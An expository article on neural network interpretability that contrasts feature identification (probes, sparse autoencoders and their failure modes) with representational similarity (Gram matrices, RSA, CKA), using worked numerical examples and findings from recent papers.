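# Feature Identification and Representational Similarity in Neural Network Interpretability

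## Two ways to read a network's activations

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. When the network processes an input such as an image or a sentence, the list a layer produces is called the input's activation vector at that layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out from these vectors what a trained network has learned. In feature identification, they look for the properties of inputs that the network has learned to represent, and for the inputs that activate each one. In the study of representational similarity, they look for inputs that the network responds to in nearly the same way. Both approaches start from the same vectors, but the results of one often don't answer the question studied in the other.

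### The table and its columns

Stacking a layer's activation vectors for n inputs gives a table H with n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per unit. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), a paper on comparing networks, uses this layout. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) instead has one input per column, so the transpose appears in a different place in its formulas.

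A unit is one coordinate of the activation vector, which in many networks is a single artificial neuron. Its column lists its response to every input, and its tuning is the way that response varies across inputs. The term "tuning" comes from neuroscience. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) compares a tuned neuron to a radio set to one station, because the neuron responds to a certain range of values of some property, such as the orientation of an edge.

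Reading a direction generalizes reading a unit. A direction is given by a vector v of d weights, one for each unit. Taking the weighted sum of the entries in each row of H gives a new column of n numbers, Hv. A unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A layer has infinitely many directions, and the informative ones need not match any of its d units.

A feature is a property of inputs that the network represents, usually as a direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In the model they adopt, feature i has a value f_i on each input and a fixed direction w_i, and the activation vector is the weighted sum

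h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + ...

The value is how much of the property this input has, and the direction is where in the layer that amount shows up. The linear representation hypothesis is that trained networks approximately fit this model for high-level concepts. Methods that assume it may be unreliable for networks where it is false. The word "features" can also be confusing, because in the mathematics of kernels it often means the whole activation vector. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) uses it that way.

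### The rows and the similarity matrix

We can compare two inputs by taking the inner product of their rows, which multiplies the rows entry by entry and adds the results. The inner product is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, positive when they point in broadly the same direction, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Its magnitude also grows with the vectors' lengths. The cosine divides the inner product by both lengths, giving a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the angle. For example, (1, 1) and (3, 3) have an inner product of 6 and a cosine of 1 because they point in the same direction.

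The inner products of all pairs of rows of H form the n-by-n similarity matrix K = HH^T, also called a Gram matrix. K also determines every distance between inputs, because the squared distance between inputs i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. Together, these distances describe how the inputs are arranged as points in activation space, and this arrangement is called the representational geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei define the geometry directly through a matrix of pairwise distances between stimuli. Saying that a network treats inputs as alike means that their vectors lie close together or point in nearly the same direction, both of which can be computed from K.

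### Four inputs, two units

Let the inputs be a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and let the layer have two units. One responds with 1 to red and −1 to blue, the other with 1 to circles and −1 to squares. The table H is then:

| Input | Colour unit | Shape unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | 1 |
| Blue square | −1 | −1 |

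The inner product of red circle and red square is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, and that of red circle and blue square is −1 − 1 = −2. Working through all the pairs gives K:

| | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Red square | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue square | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The columns of H show that the layer has a colour feature and a shape feature, and that the colour unit activates for both red inputs and is unaffected by shape. The entries of K show how similarly the network represents each pair of inputs, without naming the features. Two inputs that share one property are moderately similar (inner product 0, distance 2), and two that share none are as dissimilar as any pair gets (inner product −2, distance about 2.83), so the four points form a square. K also shows that the two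 properties count equally, which the names "colour" and "shape" don't convey. A red circle is exactly as close to a red square as it is to a blue circle. If the shape unit responded with 3 and −3 instead, the layer would have the same two features, but the red circle would be much closer to the blue circle than to the red square.

### More features than units

The example has one unit per feature, but real layers may have to represent many more features than they have units. A layer that does so is said to use superposition, and its feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. Two units allow only two perpendicular directions, so if the network in the example also had to represent size, the size direction would overlap with the direction for colour, shape or both. A readout along one direction would then also pick up some of the other features, which researchers call interference.

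Superposition is only useful to a network if later layers can still distinguish the features. Shi and colleagues' definition therefore requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy. In their smallest example, two features, each either 0 or 1, share one unit whose activation is the first value minus the second. An activation of 1 means that only the first feature is present, and −1 means that only the second is. An activation of 0 is ambiguous because the features could be both absent or both present. If each feature is present independently with a small probability p, both are present with probability p², so the scheme almost always works for rare features.

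A unit that responds to several features (a polysemantic unit) is not enough alone to establish superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features and two units. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, because the unit axes no longer line up with the feature directions, but those directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

### Three questions that often run together

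People often misunderstand interpretability results because they confuse three questions: what features a network has, which inputs it represents as similar, and whether two networks are similar.

Claims about features vary widely in strength, and Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels. The weakest claim is that the activations carry some information about the property. The second is that a decoder of a stated type recovers the property's value accurately, and the third is that the researcher has found the direction itself. The last three concern the network's behaviour: that a reconstruction can replace the activations without changing what the model does, that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and that the account predicts the results of interventions that were not used to fit it. Evidence for one level does not necessarily support the next. For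 example, a probe (a simple model trained to read a named property from activations) can recover a feature's value even when the data are not enough to determine its direction, and finding the correct direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it.

We can tell which inputs a network represents similarly from K alone, and we can compute K without a list of features. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) first defines a model's similarity structure as the table of cosines among its vectors for a dataset. As a separate step, it compares two models by counting how many of each input's nearest neighbours the two tables share.

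K lets us compare two networks without matching their units, which have no natural correspondence. Suppose a second network represents shape with its first unit and colour with its second. The columns of its H are swapped relative to the first network's, but its K is identical. K is also the same size for a layer of two units as for a layer of two thousand, as long as both networks are given the same inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), two standard scores for comparing networks, rely on these properties.

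Whether two networks are alike still depends on the definition of similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar when they contain exactly the same information about the input, whatever their geometry. For example, a network with a single unit could code the red circle as 0, the red square as 1, the blue circle as 2 and the blue square as 3. This activation identifies the input perfectly, as does the pair of activations in the original example, so the two representations are equivalent under this definition. But the points now lie on a line instead of a square, and the red square and the blue circle are now neighbours, whereas before they were as far apart as any two inputs.

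Even someone who cares only about geometry has to choose a measure, and different measures preserve different relations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that a rise in one similarity score does not imply that two representations are converging in every aspect of their geometry. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that without an account of what the dimensions encode, nobody can specify what two systems ought to agree about, so researchers can only compare measures with one another, and the measures disagree on the same data. That seems right about shared features, but it is less of a problem for someone studying geometry for its own sake. Liu and colleagues take roughly this view, holding that the standard linear scores are not flawed but measure something specific, similarity in activity coordinates.

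Someone inspecting a model needs to know what each method can show. Two models can have the same features and still get a low similarity score, and a high score does not identify which features they share. A list of a model's features, without their relative strengths, is not enough to determine which inputs the model will treat as alike.

### Origins in neuroscience and psychology

Neuroscientists began by studying single cells. In what Kriegeskorte and Wei cite as the classic case, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and found that the firing rate of many neurons in the primary visual cortex depended on the edge's position and orientation. A bell-shaped curve described this dependence well. In 1972 Barlow set out the single-cell approach in five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation*. One was that understanding the nervous system requires looking at interactions between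 cells, rather than at anything larger or smaller.

The programme did well in early visual areas and less well elsewhere. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, it could not fully explain activity in many associative and motor areas. The activity of neurons in motor areas, for example, reflected high-level properties of a movement, such as its speed, as well as low-level ones such as muscle force. Knowing roughly what each cell prefers also does not always determine the population's geometry. *Linking neural population formatting to function* gives the example of MT, a visual area whose neurons respond to the direction of motion and whose responses also change with the expected reward. Simulated neurons with identical tuning for direction, but random differences in how strongly reward affected them, could form populations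 that represented direction and reward on separate dimensions or on the same ones.

The study of geometry developed around recordings of large populations, especially brain imaging, often with natural images in place of simple controlled stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the two approaches as having developed in "disconnected literatures", although they are mathematically related. The tuning of every neuron determines the geometry, just as H determines K, but the geometry does not determine the tuning. In their example, two populations of neurons both encode the orientation of edges but have different geometries, because one is narrowly tuned and the other broadly. If each neuron responds only to a narrow range of orientations, edges 30 degrees apart may activate entirely different neurons, which puts them as far apart in the geometry as edges 90 degrees apart. With broad tuning the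 responses overlap, and edges 30 degrees apart lie much closer together than edges 90 degrees apart.

Psychologists had a parallel dispute about how people judge similarity. Hahn et al. (2003) name its two classical positions, the spatial account associated with Roger Shepard and the feature-based account of Amos Tversky. In the spatial account, stimuli are points, and two stimuli are more similar the closer their points are. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that the probability of generalizing a learned response from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them.

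Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted that distances were the right model at all. Distance is symmetric, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Distance also obeys the triangle inequality, under which two things that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Yet Jamaica resembles Cuba (they are near each other) and Cuba resembled Russia (in politics), while Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Tversky proposed to describe each object as a set of features and to compute similarity by what he called the contrast model:

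S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, and f measures how salient a set of features is. θ weights the features that the objects share, α those that only a has, and β those that only b has. Unequal α and β make similarity asymmetric.

The four-input example fits both accounts. If each object is described by its set of features, such as {red, circle} for the red circle, and f counts features, with θ = 1 and α = β = ½, then an object compared with itself scores 2, a pair with one feature in common scores 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, and a pair with none scores −1 − 1 = −2. These scores are the entries of K. The agreement has limits because distances computed from K always obey the triangle inequality, and because K is symmetric by construction, so no similarity matrix of this form can reproduce the asymmetries that Tversky reported.

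A later critique, *On the similarity of features*, objects that people pick out features by judging similarity, so nobody can define the features in advance or independently of context. Tversky had partly conceded this, acknowledging that any experimental test of his axioms also tests the experimenter's choice of features. In the example, the choice was easy because the inputs varied only in colour and shape. The features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights.

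## Finding the features a network has learned

Before estimating a network's features, researchers have to decide what would count as finding one. The working definition so far treats a feature as a property of the input, a direction in activation space, and a variable that the network computes with, all at once. These three often coincide, but they don't have to.

### What counts as a feature

Suppose the network with the colour unit and the shape unit only has to separate circles from squares, so its next layer computes 0 × colour + 1 × shape. Researchers can read an input's colour from the first unit without error, but flipping that unit from 1 to −1 does not change the output. Colour is then a feature in the sense that the activations encode it, and it has its own direction, but the network does not use it to compute its output. Researchers can only discover this by inspecting the later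 weights or by changing the unit and observing the output.

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes the reverse case, a variable that a network uses but that does not correspond to any property of the input. A network that repeats some internal step might count the repetitions. This counter might well have a direction, but someone who looked only at which inputs activate it would struggle to interpret it. Smith suggests that networks could plausibly contain such a counter, but does not report finding one in a real model.

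Other definitions rely on human judgement or on a hypothetical network. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) defines features by what people can discern in perceptual experiments, so colour counts as a feature and the counter probably does not. Smith also discusses a tentative definition from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), in which a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. Under this definition, we cannot tell whether the colour example is a feature without training the larger network.

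### Probes and labelled concepts

Supervised methods start from a property that the researcher has already named, such as "written in French". The researcher collects inputs that have it (t = 1) and inputs that lack it (t = 0), runs the network on all of them, and records each one's activation vector h at a chosen layer. A linear probe turns h into a probability,

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and the logistic function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that minimize

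−Σ [t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the labelled inputs and grows when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct label. The last term penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting. The resulting w is a direction in activation space. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) score probes by their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random input with the property above a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

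The four-input example shows how a probe can be accurate without finding the right direction. If the only training inputs are the red circle (1, 1), labelled "red", and the blue square (−1, −1), labelled "not red", the penalized probe puts equal weight on colour and shape. It classifies both training inputs correctly but gives the red square (1, −1) a probability of exactly ½ of being red. Kantamneni and colleagues found a real case in a dataset of text written by humans and ChatGPT. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and a probe that seemed to detect AI writing responded most strongly to punctuation.

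Probes can also succeed by memorizing their training data, especially if they are small neural networks instead of linear functions. Researchers check for this with a control task. They assign labels at random, for example by tossing a coin for each word in the vocabulary, and train the same kind of probe to predict them. The network wasn't trained to represent these labels, so any accuracy the probe reaches comes from the probe. The further accuracy on the real property exceeds accuracy on the control task, the stronger the evidence that the network represents that property. However, a control task doesn't distinguish properties the network uses from those it represents but doesn't use, like colour in the example.

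A researcher can instead use the same labelled inputs to look for a single unit that already tracks the property. One way is to rank units by the size of the difference between their mean activations on inputs with and without the property. The best match may have little to do with the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues searched thousands of candidates for one that picked out headlines from the Obama administration, and the best, with an AUC of 0.78, seemed to activate on strings of numbers and mathematical notation. The method also needs a list of concepts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that tools for describing units in vision models either require annotated concepts in advance or produce broad descriptions that don't locate the concept in the image.

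### Sparse autoencoders

Unsupervised methods use only the network's activations. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is a candidate feature.

An SAE's encoder computes one number for each latent, f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where x is the activation vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes the rows of W_enc as detectors, which determine when a feature is present, and the columns of W_dec as the features' directions. The list f is the sparse code, and most of its entries should be zero. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has units. *Sanity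 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, or 32 per unit.

With so many directions, an SAE could rebuild any vector in countless ways. The standard loss therefore adds a penalty on the code:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total activation of the latents multiplied by a constant λ. The decoder's columns must have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking every f_i and lengthening the columns to compensate.

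In this example, a layer has two units and its SAE has three latents, A, B and C. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and every bias is zero, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The activation vector is x = (1.3, 1.6).

| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | After keeping the largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1.3 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.78 + 1.28 = 2.06 | 2.06 |

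If all three latents stayed active, the decoder would return (2.54, 3.25), about twice the original, because C's direction overlaps with the other two. A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping the k largest encoder outputs and setting the rest to zero. With k = 1, only C stays active, and the decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648). The squared error is 0.064² + 0.048² = 0.0064, tiny compared with the vector's squared length of 4.25.

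The L1 penalty leads to the same choice. With λ = 0.4, the lowest possible loss is 1.08 using A and B together and 0.79 using C alone. But C's best activation falls from 2.06 to 1.86, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) identifies this conflict between sparsity and accurate values as the motivation for the newer variants. TopK drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents, though it usually needs an extra loss term to revive latents that never activate. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, leaves activations above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. With thresholds of 1.8 in the example, C would keep its full activation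 of 2.06, and A and B would drop to zero.

The loss can't distinguish between two explanations of C because it is the same for both. C could be a third feature that the network stores in superposition. Or the network could have only two features, say red and circle, and C could be a shortcut that the SAE has learned for red circles.

### Single units and learned directions

The three latents also show why single units often respond to several unrelated things. An input that activates only C at strength 2 gives the first unit a value of 1.2, and so does an input that activates only A at strength 1.2. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. Superposition makes some of this mixing unavoidable, and Klindt and colleagues find it more surprising that any units are interpretable at all. They suggest that some are because the network applies its nonlinear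 function to each unit separately, which distinguishes the unit axes from other directions.

People seem to find learned directions easier to interpret. An early result came from word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compared a sparse, non-negative code for words with one produced by singular value decomposition, a standard method that does not aim for sparsity. The sparse code scored 92% precision on a test of human interpretability, compared with 46% for the other, though the two predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well.

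Klindt and colleagues automated the test for image networks by scoring each direction on how similar the images that activate it most are to one another. Directions from K-means clustering scored higher than both individual units and directions from a small SAE. The similarity measure agreed reasonably well with human choices only in the early layers of the network they checked, which limits how far the result extends.

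*Local vs distributed representations* (Colin et al., 2024) tested whether people find learned directions easier to understand than single neurons. The researchers took 80 neurons from ResNet50, an image classifier, and collected the 300 images that activated each one most. They then used matrix factorization, rather than an SAE, to break down the activations on each neuron's images into non-negative directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine that barely did, and chose which of two further images belonged with the strong ones. The researchers recruited 560 participants and analysed the answers of 393. In all three experiments, people did better with the learned directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Setting a direction's activation to zero also usually reduced the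 network's output score more than doing the same to a neuron, so the directions were more important to the network's decisions.

Participants could succeed at the task just by recognizing categories. If the strong images are all fish and the weak ones are all dogs, they don't need to work out which visual pattern matters. The second experiment matched the categories as closely as possible, and the advantage remained, although Colin and colleagues think the control only partly worked. They also warn that the task measures whether a set of images looks coherent, not whether participants understand what the images have in common.

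Chiaburu and colleagues ran a much smaller study of SAE latents in vision models, asking 16 people to explain two latents and predict their activations. Most identified "branches" and "water" correctly but had more trouble with the predictions. A language model did the same task from captions, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is weak support for replacing human judges with automatic ones, as most SAE research now does.

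### Known features and random directions

A direction that people can interpret may still not be one of the network's features. To test directly whether SAEs recover the true features, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. They built each activation vector from about 20 of these features and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

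When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (an SAE with nested dictionaries) explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features, and it is most likely to miss rare features, which may be the ones a researcher most wants to find.

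Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder, and in another they fixed the encoder. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. Among BatchTopK SAEs, the soft-frozen ones scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did as well or better at changing one fact in the model while leaving others unchanged. When a single latent was used as a probe, even SAEs with fully random directions could match ordinary ones.

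The soft-frozen result is less damaging to SAEs than it looks. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to a given random vector, so a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. Leask and colleagues count two latents from Gemma SAEs as similar at a cosine of 0.4, so a soft-frozen SAE has enough freedom to learn a fair approximation of many features. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse in several tests. For the JumpReLU type, they explained around 60% of the variance against 85%, and only about 30% of the latents with random encoders scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The probing result is harder to dismiss. Some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a given concept by chance, which explains the result. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of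 how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

Even when an SAE recovers real structure, how finely it divides that structure depends on the size of its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. They called this feature splitting. It may be harmless if the finer latents just subdivide the coarse one, but there is no obvious place to stop, because a large enough dictionary could give each data point its own latent. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and doubts that the world has a natural decomposition that would settle the question.

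Feature absorption is a more troublesome error, which Korznikov and colleagues list among the known ways that SAEs corrupt features. Suppose a network represents a greyhound as the sum of a dog direction (1, 0) and a greyhound direction (0, 1). Two accurate latents would have a total activation of 2 on a greyhound. A single latent pointing along the diagonal gives the same reconstruction with an activation of about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower. The "dog" latent then activates on every dog except greyhounds. A researcher who reads the examples that activate it most strongly would call it a dog latent and would have no reason to suspect that it misses greyhounds.

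Sparsity can also merge independent features. Leask et al. and Smith both give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two per input. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one per input. The larger SAE is sparser, but it doesn't show that the network treats colour and shape separately.

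These problems matter most for researchers who hope that SAEs will reveal canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that don't break down further. Leask and colleagues tested this hope on SAEs of different sizes for GPT-2 and Gemma. They began by inserting latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a procedure they call stitching. Some latents improved reconstruction by adding information that the smaller SAEs had missed, which showed that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. One such latent activated on the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. Other latents duplicated information that the smaller SAEs already captured, so adding them made reconstruction worse unless they replaced existing latents.

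Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large one, treating each direction as an activation vector. This "meta-SAE" broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on the network. The researchers conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete set of indivisible features.

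The evidence that latents in larger SAEs are composites is incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so an Einstein latent might also contain information specific to Einstein, beyond the concepts associated with him. But even if it does, SAEs still don't find a unique set of features, and those trained from different random seeds also learn partly different latents. Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This is sensible as long as nobody treats the chosen dictionary as the definitive list of the network's features.

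### Usefulness as a test

Since nobody can check an SAE against a real model's true features, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a practical task. They collected 113 classification datasets and trained probes on SAE latents, choosing the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five kinds of probe trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its performance on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

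With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful gain with few training examples or classes of unequal size, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase.

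Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes can seem to have an advantage because they are compared with weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined SAE latents across all the words in a prompt, SAE probes beat the standard probes, which read only the last word, on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a probe to the baselines that could also use every word.

One argument for SAEs is that they might find properties nobody thought to label, while a probe needs labels from the start. An experiment on CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, offers some support. Using an SAE latent for ungrammatical text, the researchers found sentences that the dataset had wrongly marked as grammatical. On the mislabelled examples, the latent did much better than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But the researchers could also find the same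 kind of error by checking where the logistic regression probe disagreed with the labels. SAEs still had a practical advantage, because public tools already describe their latents and because they can separate several contributing properties where a probe gives only one direction. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a perfect list of the model's features might improve probes only a little. Their results are good evidence against using SAEs to build classifiers for known concepts, but much weaker evidence about whether the latents are real features.

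### Representations without a direction

The criticisms so far concern how well SAEs find features, but Smith questions how much of a network can be described by such features at all. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and Smith considers this well supported. The strong version is that they represent all or nearly all of their features this way. Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong version and this assumption were both true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network's whole computation, and researchers could look for dangerous behaviour by checking each entry.

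Smith's main argument against the strong version, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave according to a rule without containing an explicit statement of it. A chess-playing network might have a direction for the position of a knight, but no feature for the rule governing how knights move. Many circuits and heuristics could together produce legal moves instead, and a longer catalogue of features would then still not include the rule. The meaning of a direction can also depend on where the network uses it. In small language models, Smith found latents that helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural, though the examples that most strongly activated them suggested a narrower meaning.

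Some features may also need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work that used a cluster of GPT-2 latents to reconstruct activations for weekday names and found that the resulting points formed a cycle. An SAE can represent such a circle with several latents, but no single latent encodes the cyclic order of the days.

SAEs can still be useful, since they need only the weak hypothesis and superposition. Smith, who worked on them at Google DeepMind, does not claim otherwise. But a complete list of a network's features might still leave out part of its computation, which undermines the plan to certify the network as safe by checking such a list.

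### Practice in 2026

Researchers have kept developing SAEs while losing confidence in the scores they use to compare them. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, and each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the extra latents in the larger ones. This should discourage specific latents from taking over cases that a general latent would otherwise cover. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations, so their latents describe a step of the computation. Some researchers have begun to train SAEs with concepts that people supply, which makes the training partly supervised. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 as probes and found that newer designs did slightly better,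 but the trend was not statistically significant.

Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of SAE on three vision models and three image datasets, and compared seven common measures across the 27 combinations. All had high reconstruction scores, but these did not predict interpretability. One TopK SAE explained 95% of the variance but had an automatic interpretability score of only 0.02, while a matching pursuit SAE explained 98% and scored 0.43. Two measures designed to capture interpretability did not correlate with each other. The sparser SAEs also had more strongly overlapping directions, although the linear representation hypothesis suggests that sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions should occur together. This correlation probably reflects differences between the three SAE types more than a general law, because sparsity hardly varied within each type. Poor captions can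 also cause a low automatic interpretability score, because the procedure first turns image patches into captions.

The measures can be tested on cases with known answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets up 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations, three deliberately damaged SAEs, and an "oracle" built from the true features. If a benchmark cannot rank the oracle above the damaged SAEs, its scores are weak evidence of feature recovery. The frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues provide a similar check for real activations, much as a control task does for a probe.

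Researchers still use SAEs to generate hypotheses about a model, which they then check by other means. Naghashyar and colleagues studied how a language model changes when developers train it to handle images. They started from an SAE for the original model, continued training it on the new model's activations, and measured how far each latent's direction had turned. About 5% of latents had both turned substantially and become active on images. They selected those that activated more often on questions about position, such as what is to the left of an object, and used neutral prompts to exclude any that responded only to words like "left". They then removed the remaining latents' contributions to test whether the model relied on them. They also traced these latents' activation to a small group of attention heads, which move information between positions in the input.

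## Finding which inputs activate a feature

A direction in activation space is a list of weights, whether it comes from a single unit, a probe or an SAE. To find what it represents, researchers look at the inputs that activate it, write a description such as "dogs", and test whether the description is right. The description can be wrong in several ways, and a list of strongly activating inputs, the most common evidence for it, reveals only some of them.

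### Precision, sensitivity and causal role

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images show dogs, and a researcher has labelled three SAE latents "dogs". A latent's precision is the share of its activating images that show dogs, and its sensitivity is the share of dog images that activate it. To test a latent's causal role, the researcher sets it to zero on the dog images that activate it and measures the change in the network's average probability for the answer "dog".

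| Latent | Images that activate it | Of these, dogs | Precision | Sensitivity | Probability of "dog" before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90, 0.40 |
| Q | 190 | 95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90, 0.45 |
| R | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90, 0.89 |

Latent P does not activate on nearly half the dog images, just as a latent affected by absorption might not activate on greyhounds. But someone who looked at 20 of the images that do activate it would typically find dogs in 18 of them and accept the label. Latent Q might respond to fur. Latent R tracks dogs well, but the network hardly uses it, much as the network that only had to separate circles from squares did not use its colour unit.

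Setting a latent to zero means replacing the activation vector h with h − f_i d_i, where f_i is the latent's activation and d_i its direction, and then running the later layers as usual. For a direction v of length 1 that isn't part of an SAE, the replacement is h − (h · v)v. A large effect doesn't confirm the description, since P and Q both have a large effect.

Precision also depends on the dataset. If the test set had ten times as many images without dogs, in the same proportions, Q would activate on 950 of them and its precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.09. Its sensitivity would stay the same because it depends only on the dog images.

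### Top-activating examples

The usual first step is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the top ten or twenty. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can be badly misleading when all the inputs come from a single dataset. The study used 624,712 sentences from four sources to examine BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described dated historical events, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

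Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction, because a random direction is about as likely to produce one.

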